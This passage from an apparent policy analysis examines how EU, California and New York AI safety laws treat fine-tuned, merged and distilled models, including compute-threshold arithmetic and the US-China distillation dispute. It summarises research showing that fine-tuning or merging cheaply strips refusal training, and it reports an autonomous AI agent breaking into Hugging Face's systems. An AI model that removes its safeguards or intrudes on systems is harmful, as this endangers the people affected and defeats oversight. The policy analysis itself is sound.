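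Removing safeguards can take even less. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers cheaply undid the training that made a model refuse dangerous requests, while largely preserving its other abilities. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Halawi and colleagues got GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service, even though the company screened the data. These models are now several generations old, and safeguards may have improved since. But anyone who has a model's weights can change it much more freely than a customer of an online service can.

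It is much less clear how much real harm this has caused. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce". They think one reason may be that it is hard to trace a harm to a modification, since the press usually reports how someone misused an AI system but not which version of a model the system used.

These results suggest that the one-third rule is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. It would apply to a firm that spent months teaching a model Portuguese but not to someone who spent an afternoon removing the model's safeguards. For most models, though, the rule only determines who has to update the paperwork, and it works well enough for that.

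### Duties for modifiers

A law could place duties on modifiers, or it could require the original developer to prepare for what they might do. One advantage of placing all the duties on the original developer is that only a few large companies are involved. They can test how easily someone could make their model dangerous, allow a safety margin for later improvements and tell modifiers which changes to avoid. If they run the model themselves, they can also vet customers and watch for misuse.

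Most of those controls disappear once people have downloaded an open-weight model's weights. The developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer or anticipate every change. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law barred the parent from doing. The European guidelines partly prevent this by counting work done on the provider's behalf as the provider's own.

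Another reason to place duties on modifiers is that the original developer may be abroad. If an American firm fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model and sells access to it, California officials can enforce rules against the firm much more easily than against the original developer. Under the narrower reading of SB 53, however, the firm isn't a frontier developer unless it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

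However, open-weight models have many modifiers, often individuals or small groups, and many of them know little about the model they started from. A student whose fine-tuning has accidentally weakened a safeguard may have no way to find out. Requiring every modified model to be tested would cost a large company almost nothing relative to its budget, but it could end a hobby project. It could also overwhelm regulators and the limited number of people who can assess such tests. If safety law did push AI development toward a few large companies, a broad testing duty on modifiers would be one of the most likely causes.

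Williams and colleagues propose starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and duties for original developers, while governments monitor whether modified models cause harm. If they do, modifiers would have duties only when the original model was already under regulation and one of two other conditions applied:

- The modifier had significantly altered the model's safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly.
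- The modifier had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large improvement at tasks in high-risk fields or heavy use of compute.

They suggest counting compute use as heavy from perhaps 10 percent of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. With the European threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Modifiers who met the conditions would have to register and show either that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had brought it back down.

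This test is better than one based on compute alone because it also depends on what the modifier did. It would cover someone who spent an afternoon removing safeguards, but not a firm teaching a model Portuguese, unless the firm used a great deal of compute. It would also exempt a student who weakened a safeguard unknowingly.

The registration duty has two weaknesses. Someone who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to register, so the duty would mainly affect companies and researchers who already want to follow the law. It would also miss models derived from an unregulated one. If the rules covered only models above 10²⁵ FLOP, firms building on DeepSeek-V3 would not meet the first condition and so would not have to register, however capable their final model became. Applying the test to the modified model as well as the original would fix this second weakness.

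People also sometimes have good reason to change safeguards. The AI Wire reports that after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company tried to analyze the attack code with leading closed models, but they refused. It finished the work with an open-weight model on its own servers. A rule that treated every altered safeguard as dangerous would burden security teams that need a model to handle harmful material, so it is important that the proposal includes the option of showing that a modified model will stay in a restricted setting.

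### Effects on open release

People and companies that modify open-weight models have almost no duties under today's laws, so safety rules are more likely to harm them indirectly, by discouraging developers from publishing weights. The EU's systemic-risk duties give developers some reason not to publish, because a provider must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which is harder when it can't withdraw or repair the copies that others have. Requirements to vet customers or monitor fine-tuning would discourage publication much more, since a developer could meet them only by keeping the weights to itself.

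Open release has so far shown no sign of shrinking overall. The number of public models on Hugging Face grew by more than a fifth over the period its August report covers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* describes "a surge of openness" in 2026, though the Initiative campaigns for open-source software. According to The AI Wire, Chinese companies released larger open models than American companies did in almost every month of the year, with up to 2.78 trillion parameters.

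However, these figures are weak evidence of the law's effect. The Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026, which is when Hugging Face's data end, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the growth also comes from small models and derivatives that the rules barely affect. When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower European threshold of 10²³ FLOP, according to The Stack, compared with nearly 2 million models on Hugging Face. The total on Hugging Face could keep rising for years even if the largest developers stopped publishing their best weights.

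Shifts between regions are no better as evidence. Lambert and Brand found that European models were the base for 58 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 but only 4 percent by February 2026. The AI Act may not explain this decline, because Europe's early lead depended on two models from the French company Mistral, and its share fell as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released popular alternatives. Downloads of European models still grew 2.5-fold in the year to March 2026. The Act also applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, so its terms give Chinese developers no advantage over European ones.

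Developers' behavior near the threshold would be better evidence. If the rules discouraged open release, unusually many open-weight models, but not closed ones, should have training compute just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Licenses that excluded European users only for models above the threshold would be another sign. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used just under 10²⁵ FLOP, but its later training probably took the total over the threshold, which a developer trying to avoid the European rules would have been unlikely to allow.

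## Models made by merging others

Someone who downloads two fine-tuned versions of the same open-weight model can often combine them by doing arithmetic on their parameters. This needs no training data and may take only minutes. Merging is a problem for rules based on training compute. It uses almost no compute, so a rule that counts only the added compute will miss it, while a rule that counts the compute behind all the parent models could make a hobbyist responsible for a frontier model.

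### How merging works

The simplest method is weight averaging. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two models, the merged model is

θ_new = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first model's share. DiLoCo also averages copies of a model, but it does so throughout training, while merging combines models that have already finished training separately.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a more flexible method. A task vector, τ, is the difference between a fine-tuned model's parameters and those of its base model. A developer can add several task vectors to the base:

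θ_new = θ_base + λ₁ × τ₁ + λ₂ × τ₂ + …

Suppose a base model has two parameters, 1.00 and 2.00. Fine-tuning on mathematics changes them to 1.30 and 1.90, so the task vector is (0.30, −0.10). Fine-tuning another copy on Japanese changes them to 1.10 and 2.40, so that task vector is (0.10, 0.40). Setting λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 adds both vectors to the base in full and produces 1.40 and 2.30. Setting λ₁ and λ₂ to one-half produces 1.20 and 2.15, the average of the two fine-tuned models.

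The two task vectors change the second parameter in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancel out. A method called TIES reduces this interference. It discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each parameter, it then determines whether the remaining changes are mainly increases or decreases, and averages only the changes in that direction. If none of the changes here is small enough to discard, TIES ignores the −0.10 and produces 1.20 and 2.40. Another method, DARE, sets randomly chosen changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Developers often combine it with TIES.

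These methods usually need models with a common ancestor. Even two models with the same design can store the same skill in different places if they start training from different random numbers. Averaging them is like averaging two spreadsheets whose columns are in different orders. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters only slightly, so fine-tuned versions of one base mostly keep the same arrangement. Developers can also stack layers from different models, which doesn't require a common ancestor, but the result is often useless because each layer receives inputs unlike those it had in training.

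### What merging can achieve

A merged model's performance depends heavily on the recipe, meaning the choice of parents, method and λ values. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, automated this choice in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). Their program tried 1,000 recipes for combining a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. All three parents came from the same base model, Mistral-7B. The best merged model solved 52.0 percent of 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best parent solved 30.0 percent. Merging the same parents using TIES with standard settings produced a model that solved only 4.4 percent. Fine-tuning a single parent on the problems that guided the search gave a score of at most 43.2 percent.

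Some of the gain may come from better Japanese rather than better mathematics, because an answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was in Japanese. A model made by stacking layers scored 36.4 percent after a similar search. Both parent models in that test also came from Mistral-7B, so the result is not evidence that stacking works for unrelated models.

Companies also merge their own models. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the Canadian company built a model with 111 billion parameters. Its teams fine-tuned six copies of one starting model, each for an area such as code, safety or mathematics, and the company merged them by weighted averaging. It then trained six more specialists from the merged model, averaged those and trained the result again. Task vectors gave no significant improvement over averaging. The final model scored about the same as GPT-4o on a test of customer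 service tasks (51.7 against 51.2). Cohere calls this approach decentralized because its teams worked separately, but one company owned every model and decided how to train and merge them.

Merging can also let organizations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a method with three steps:

1. A coordinator trains a model on public data and shares it.
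2. Each data owner adds a new module, called an expert, and trains it on its own data. Everything that came from the public model stays fixed, which keeps the experts compatible with one another.
3. The coordinator collects the experts and joins them into a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to the most suitable experts.

The researchers acted as the owners, using seven datasets that included news, code and academic papers. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method they tried. In a smaller experiment, the method scored slightly higher than a model trained on the combined data with the same compute (47.8 against 46.3), but lower than one trained with twice the compute (51.5).

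Both FlexOlmo and a 2026 method that extends it to post-training come from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, starting from one family of 7-billion-parameter models. They then averaged the shared parts, joined the experts and trained a router on a small sample of the data. The mathematics and code experts also went through mid-training, a stage before post-training that uses a large body of specialized text.

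| Method | Overall score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| Weight averaging, with mid-training | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Weight averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 78.5 |
| Separate experts with a router | 49.1 | 94.0 |
| Retraining one model, without mid-training | 47.8 | 92.8 |
| Retraining one model, with mid-training | 50.5 | 90.4 |

A common ancestor is not enough for plain averaging to work. Once mid-training had moved the models far apart, the averaged model could do almost nothing. The new method avoided this and performed nearly as well as full retraining. Updates also take less training, because a developer can replace one expert and retrain only the router. The combined model narrowly beat a 7-billion-parameter model, but it is much larger, which may explain some of its lead. Both are tiny by frontier standards.

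### What happens to safety training

Merging can pass on a parent model's bad behavior. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular methods and found that they transferred misalignment along with skills. The merged models became safer when the researchers generated examples of safe behavior and used them to guide the merge.

Merging can also repair safety training that fine-tuning has weakened. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the changes that made one model a specialist with those that made another safe, which produced a safer specialist that was still useful. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged only selected layers with a safety-trained model and reports the best balance of safety and usefulness among the methods it compared.

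The same arithmetic can remove safeguards. Subtracting a task vector weakens the behavior it represents, and mixing a safety-trained model with its own base partly undoes the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such mixtures with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell toward the base's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that these merges add no new risk, since anyone can already download the base. That is reasonable for these merges, but not for ones that combine skills from several models. The merged model of Akiba and colleagues solved some problems that none of its three parents had solved, so a merge could also produce a dangerous skill that its parents lack.

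How a merged model is made affects its safety as much as which models go into it. In the experiment by Morrison and colleagues, the safety expert scored 94.6 on safety before merging. Merging with a router preserved nearly all of that score, while plain averaging lost a good deal of it even without mid-training. Cohere got its biggest safety improvement from the training it did after merging. Good test results for the original models are therefore not enough to show that a merged model is safe, so someone has to test the merged model itself.

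### Counting the parents' compute

The European Commission's cumulative count includes the compute used to train existing weights and explicitly covers merging, but its guidelines do not explain how to count a base model that the merged models share. Suppose a hobbyist merges two fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model whose original training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One version added 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training in French, and the other added 7 × 10²³ FLOP in coding. Counting the base model's training once gives 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European threshold, although neither version reached it. Counting it once for each version gives 1.93 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower figure must be right because the base model was trained only once, but a careless modifier could easily add the two versions' published totals.

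Even a correct sum of training compute is a poor guide to a merged model's abilities. The averaged model that scored 6.5 in the 2026 experiment had more training compute behind it than any of its parents, yet it was by far the worst model. By contrast, a good merging recipe made the Japanese mathematics model much better than its parents with almost no extra compute.

California's SB 53 does not mention merging. It counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests a model with one parent. Suppose someone joins layers from two unrelated models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. On a literal reading, only one parent's training counts, and the new model stays below the 10²⁶ threshold. But courts often read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural. Counting both parents' training would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and make the result a frontier model.

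### Who is responsible for a merge

Someone who merges models probably has no duties under either law. A weighted average takes about three FLOP per parameter, or 3 × 10¹¹ for two models with 100 billion parameters each. Even Sakana AI's search would have taken only about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if each attempt at a problem involved 500 tokens. Both figures are far below the European one-third limit, which is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the hobbyist's case, so the hobbyist would not become a provider. The Commission would presume that the merged model has systemic risk, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to notify the Commission. A chain of fine-tuners can create the same gap, but only with a great deal of computing, whereas one person could create it in an evening by merging models.

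The European guidelines could be read more strictly. The one-third rule concerns the training compute "used for the modification", which could include the compute used to train the merged weights. The hobbyist would then be adding 7 × 10²³ FLOP of coding training to the French version, about 7 percent of that version's total and well below a third. But someone who stacked layers from two unrelated models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be adding 100 percent and would become a provider with all the systemic-risk duties, unless the merge fell outside commercial activity. This reading is less natural, because the person merging the models did not use that compute, but the guidelines do not rule it out.

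The American state laws are clearer because they count the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The merged model's total compute therefore does not affect someone who only combines other people's models.

When a company merges its own models rather than other developers', the European Commission treats the merging as part of one model's lifecycle, so the training of all twelve of Cohere's specialists would count toward Command A. (Cohere also can't use the open-source exemptions, because its license forbids commercial use.) In California, a company that spent 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model and 4 × 10²⁴ on each of six specialists would reach 1.04 × 10²⁶, and the law would probably apply. If one firm trained the base, six unrelated firms trained the specialists and an eighth merged them, none of the eight would have used enough compute for the law to apply. As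 with fine-tuning, the rules favor a loose group over a single company doing the same work.

### Documenting and testing a merged model

Akiba and colleagues point out that the training data behind their parent models is not public. Sakana AI therefore could not have written a full summary of the data behind its merged model, and neither could any single parent's developer. European law would require a modifier who became a provider to document only the changes. For a merge, this short record might list the parents, the recipe and any problems that guided the search. Anyone with the same parents and an exact recipe could then rebuild the model and check it.

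Testing for danger is harder to arrange. It doesn't require the parents' training data, but it costs far more than merging. Cohere used 500 measures to guide Command A's development and found that the bottleneck was evaluating the candidate models, not merging them. A hobbyist could check a few skills, but not whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The parents' developers may have the necessary experts, but they can't anticipate every combination and may never hear of the merged model. A company that sells access to the merged model could afford the tests, but these laws don't require it to run them unless it counts as a provider or frontier developer.

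Modular training with a coordinator avoids many of these problems. FlexOlmo is too small to matter here, because its total compute is below even the lower European figure of 10²³ FLOP. Each owner added at most about 8 percent of the public model's compute. Suppose a coordinator trained a public model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and seven owners each added 8 percent of that amount, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²⁶. In Europe, the coordinator would be the provider and the owners would be well below the one-third limit. California's definition might not cover the project, because no participant used 10²⁶ FLOP alone. New York and Illinois could treat the participants as a group "acting in concert", since they agreed on a shared model and a plan for combining the parts.

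Such a project could also meet the security duty more easily than a pool like Covenant AI's. Each owner would have the public model and its own expert, but only the coordinator would have the combined model before release. The coordinator could test it, ask each owner to describe its data and leave out an expert that proved dangerous. Shi and colleagues found that removing the news expert made their model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Removing an expert works as a safety measure only before anyone has downloaded the full model. Sharing an expert can also reveal a little of its owner's data. In Shi and colleagues' test, the combined model closely reproduced 0.7 percent of sampled mathematics documents, compared with 0.1 percent for a model not trained on them.

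## Models distilled from stronger ones

Merging requires the parent models' weights, so outsiders can't merge a model whose developer keeps its weights private. Distillation needs only the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher) to train a weaker one (the student). The student can acquire an ability that the teacher gained through an enormous training run, and the student's own training may fall below a compute threshold.

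### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In the older form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google popularized in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's output probabilities. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The developer runs both models on the same text and adjusts the student to reduce the gap between their probabilities. A common measure of the gap at one position in the text is

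*L* = Σᵢ *pᵢ* × log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for token *i*, *qᵢ* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss, *L*, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a high". The teacher gives "fever" a probability of 0.7, "temperature" 0.2 and "pulse" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.085 (using natural logarithms). Training moves the student toward all three of the teacher's probabilities, so it learns from a single example that "temperature" is also a reasonable choice. Developers often even out both sets of probabilities first, with a setting called temperature, so that the student learns more from the unlikely options.

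In the other form, the student learns from text written by the teacher. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If the teacher wrote "fever", the student learns only that "fever" came next. Each example therefore carries less information, but the developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually show customers its text and few or none of its probabilities, so their competitors mostly have to use this method.

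Distillation can work with very little text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

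### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known case of distillation from text dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made these by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, each for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples.

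DeepSeek reported that R1 solved an average of 79.8 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 72.6 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter one solved 55.5 percent. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and that model solved 47.0 percent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites DeepSeek's finding that the distilled models beat the small models it tried to train directly.

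The exam has few problems, and mathematics suits distillation because a developer can easily check which of the teacher's answers are right. The scores don't show that a small student can learn everything its teacher can do. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters can store far fewer facts than one with 671 billion.

Researchers still use these student models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ran its experiments on five of them. Other recent work distills narrower skills. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate agents in this way.

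### A student below the threshold

If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them for three passes would have taken about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even if every example had been as long as DeepSeek's settings allowed, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is less than half a percent of the compute used to pre-train V3, but it leaves out the pre-training of the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from. Alibaba had pre-trained that model on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's pre-training took. DeepSeek needed little compute to train the student because Alibaba had already done the pre-training and published the model. Distillation replaced the search for a way to make the model reason well, but the student still needed pre-training to gain language and general knowledge.

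The gap would be much wider with a frontier teacher. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a closed model with 400 billion active parameters per token. Another firm pre-trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It then uses the teacher to generate 100 billion tokens of answers, keeps the best fifth and trains the student on them twice. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six.

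| Step | FLOP | In the European count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Teacher writing the answers | 8 × 10²² | Yes, unless the answers are publicly accessible |
| Training the student on the best answers | 9.6 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |

The student's total is about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold for systemic risk and about one-fortieth of the compute used to train its teacher. The teacher would be above every threshold now in force, while the student would be below all those that trigger safety duties, even if it inherited the teacher's skill at, say, finding flaws in software. In Europe, the firm would have systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated the model individually. If the firm had started from someone else's open-weight model instead of pre-training its own, its share of the compute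 would be about 2 percent, far below the one-third limit, and it would probably not count as a provider.

### How Europe counts synthetic data

The European Commission expects providers to count, toward the systemic-risk threshold, the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. Providers can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They can also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

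Excluding the teacher's training is easy to defend on practical grounds. The web is full of text written by AI models, so without some limit, the training compute of several frontier models would count toward almost every new model. If a thousand small models were distilled from one teacher, each model's total would include more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run that happened once. But the exclusion fits awkwardly with the Commission's rule on merging. A company that transfers a skill between two models by merging them has to count the training compute of both, whereas a company that uses distillation counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs and train the student.

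Synthetic data matters more when it makes up much of a student's pre-training data. If the same teacher wrote half of the student's 20 trillion tokens, writing them would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. If another organization had already published the same text, the total would be 4.8 × 10²⁴. Distilling from the teacher's probabilities also raises the count, because the teacher has to process every token that the student learns from. Running this teacher over all 20 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines don't discuss that case, but it probably falls under the general rule that providers count all compute contributing to a model's capabilities.

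A company distilling its own teacher can make these calculations easily. A firm that buys answers from a closed model often can't, because it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has or how much hidden reasoning went into each answer. The firm could count the tokens it received and guess the rest, but it would have trouble estimating the compute to within the Commission's 30 percent margin. In the example with 100 billion tokens, this hardly matters because even a tenfold error would leave the student below the threshold. It would matter for a student pre-trained largely on a closed model's output.

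California's SB 53 mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. It is unclear whether computing used to generate training data counts as computing used to train the model. The computing used to train the stronger model almost certainly doesn't count.

### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a rule about distillation. Hunton explains that the version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed in 2025 defined a "frontier model" as one that either used more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or cost more than $5 million in computing and was distilled from a frontier model.

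The clause would still have missed most students made by outsiders. At the prices Jack Clark estimated in 2024, the hypothetical student in the table would have cost about $3.4–4.9 million, just under the limit. R1's students would have been exempt whatever they cost, because R1 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so wasn't a frontier model.

The bill's $100 million spending test for developers narrowed the clause further. A startup that spent $6 million on one student model would have had no duties under the bill, even though its model counted as a frontier model. The clause would have applied mainly to companies that had already trained expensive models and were distilling smaller versions of them.

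The definition of distillation had gaps too. In the New York State Senate's text, it covered any "supervised learning technique" that used a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This would have excluded a student model as large as its teacher, and arguably one trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher grading its attempts, since that isn't usually considered supervised learning. A student that matched its teacher only at designing viruses might not have counted as having similar capabilities, although it would be among the most dangerous.

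Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test for models. The definition in the New York State Senate's amended text doesn't mention distillation.

Removing the clause matters most for the large companies' own products. These companies routinely distill their best models into smaller, cheaper ones, which may reach far more users. Under the final law, a smaller version is a frontier model only if its own training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Otherwise, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it and might not have to report an incident that involved only that version. The removal therefore narrowed the duties of centralized developers but did almost nothing for small firms, which the clause had barely covered.

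### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

While New York was dropping distillation from its safety law, the practice was becoming a source of dispute between the United States and China. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models without permission to train their own. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The exchanges focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's exchanges had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, which New York's definition might not have covered.

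Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of a House committee on China.

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects when competitors distill its models in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It also argues that the resulting models probably lack the teacher's safeguards. That is plausible, because a developer who wants coding skill has little reason to collect the teacher's refusals. But the student's developer could add its own safeguards, and Anthropic's statement included no tests of the student models.

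The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train each of R1's students, though a few well-chosen examples can be valuable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company's work, and that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies.

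The American government responded in April. On the 22nd, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require officials to identify the companies responsible, publish a list of them and consider trade restrictions. The bill would also let the president block their property. In a memo the next day, the White House promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

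In July, the administration backed open-weight models but accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, a joint advisory from three security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. China called the allegations unfounded and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking to monopolize computing power, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). The American companies themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

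None of this had made distillation illegal. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that as of mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. A bipartisan House bill that month proposed only voluntary standards for preventing distillation by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The companies' own safeguards have probably had more effect so far than any government measure aimed at distillation.

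### Does distillation spread capability or create dependence?

Distillation lets more organizations build capable models. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports an estimate by Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. He made the estimate in support of the bill. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

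A student's abilities can spread further if its developer publishes the weights. Just Security cites an analysis in which a Taiwanese research institute argues that a few Chinese companies have used open-weight releases and published designs to share what they extracted. Anyone who builds on those models benefits from the original teacher without contacting its developer.

But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and only a large company can afford to train one with the most advanced abilities. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation,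 according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Events in November gave this some support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot then reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models, which suggests that it needed a frontier model to distill from but not a particular one.

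The evidence comes from anonymous sources. New American limits on renting chips abroad also took effect on 19 November, so it will be hard to tell whether any later delays come from those limits or from harder access to teacher models. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that month and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. A company with its own researchers and chips can evidently make some progress when its teacher model becomes harder to use.

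Distilled models can therefore widen access even though they depend on stronger ones. Distillation decentralizes the use and adaptation of an ability more than its first development. In early 2025, a small team without a data center could fine-tune a model distilled from R1, but it could not have made R1 itself.

### What restrictions would change

Restrictions on distillation would first reduce the spread of capability. If Harrigan's estimate is right, safeguards would have to make distillation at least ten times as expensive before independent training became cheaper. But safeguards could also make distilling the best models impractical at any price. What happened next would depend on a developer's resources. A well-funded company could train its own teacher model, which would add another large centralized developer. A small firm or a pool of contributors couldn't do that, and would need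 permission to distill another company's model.

On balance, restrictions on distillation would increase dependence for all but the few companies able to escape it. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a leading company can decide which rivals may learn from its work. Coordination between the companies would increase that power. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they told one another about distillation, and Just Security wants the government to confirm that sharing narrow security information is lawful. Sharing information about fraudulent accounts would do little harm to honest competitors, but an agreement about which customers may train models would be much more worrying.

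These pressures come from contracts and national security policy rather than from the compute thresholds. The safety laws currently favor student models, because they apply to the teacher models but not to most students. A more neutral compute threshold would not help a small developer harmed by the campaign against distillation.

Open-weight teachers are the main protection against dependence, since their developers can't withdraw copies that others already have. Sanctions could weaken that protection. Just Security acknowledges that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The October bill is more carefully drafted, because it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. A definition based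 on fraud or breach of terms would leave open-weight teachers available, but one based on the technique alone could treat a Chinese university as an attacker for distilling an American open-weight model under a license that allows it.

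## How earlier safety rules fixed or shifted a technology

The AI safety laws are too new to show whether they will keep training centralized, but rules for cars, nuclear reactors and telephones have had decades to show their effects. Some of these older rules kept a technology in use long after good alternatives had appeared. In other cases, the technology was already dominant when the rule arrived. A few rules pushed people toward decentralized technology.

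### Lock-in without a rule

A technology can become hard to displace even if no law protects it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. In its numerical example, technology A gives its first adopter a benefit of 10, and technology B gives its first adopter 4. With every ten adoptions of a technology, its benefit rises by 1 for A and by 3 for B. Both give 13 after 30 adoptions, but after 100, A gives 20 and B gives 34.

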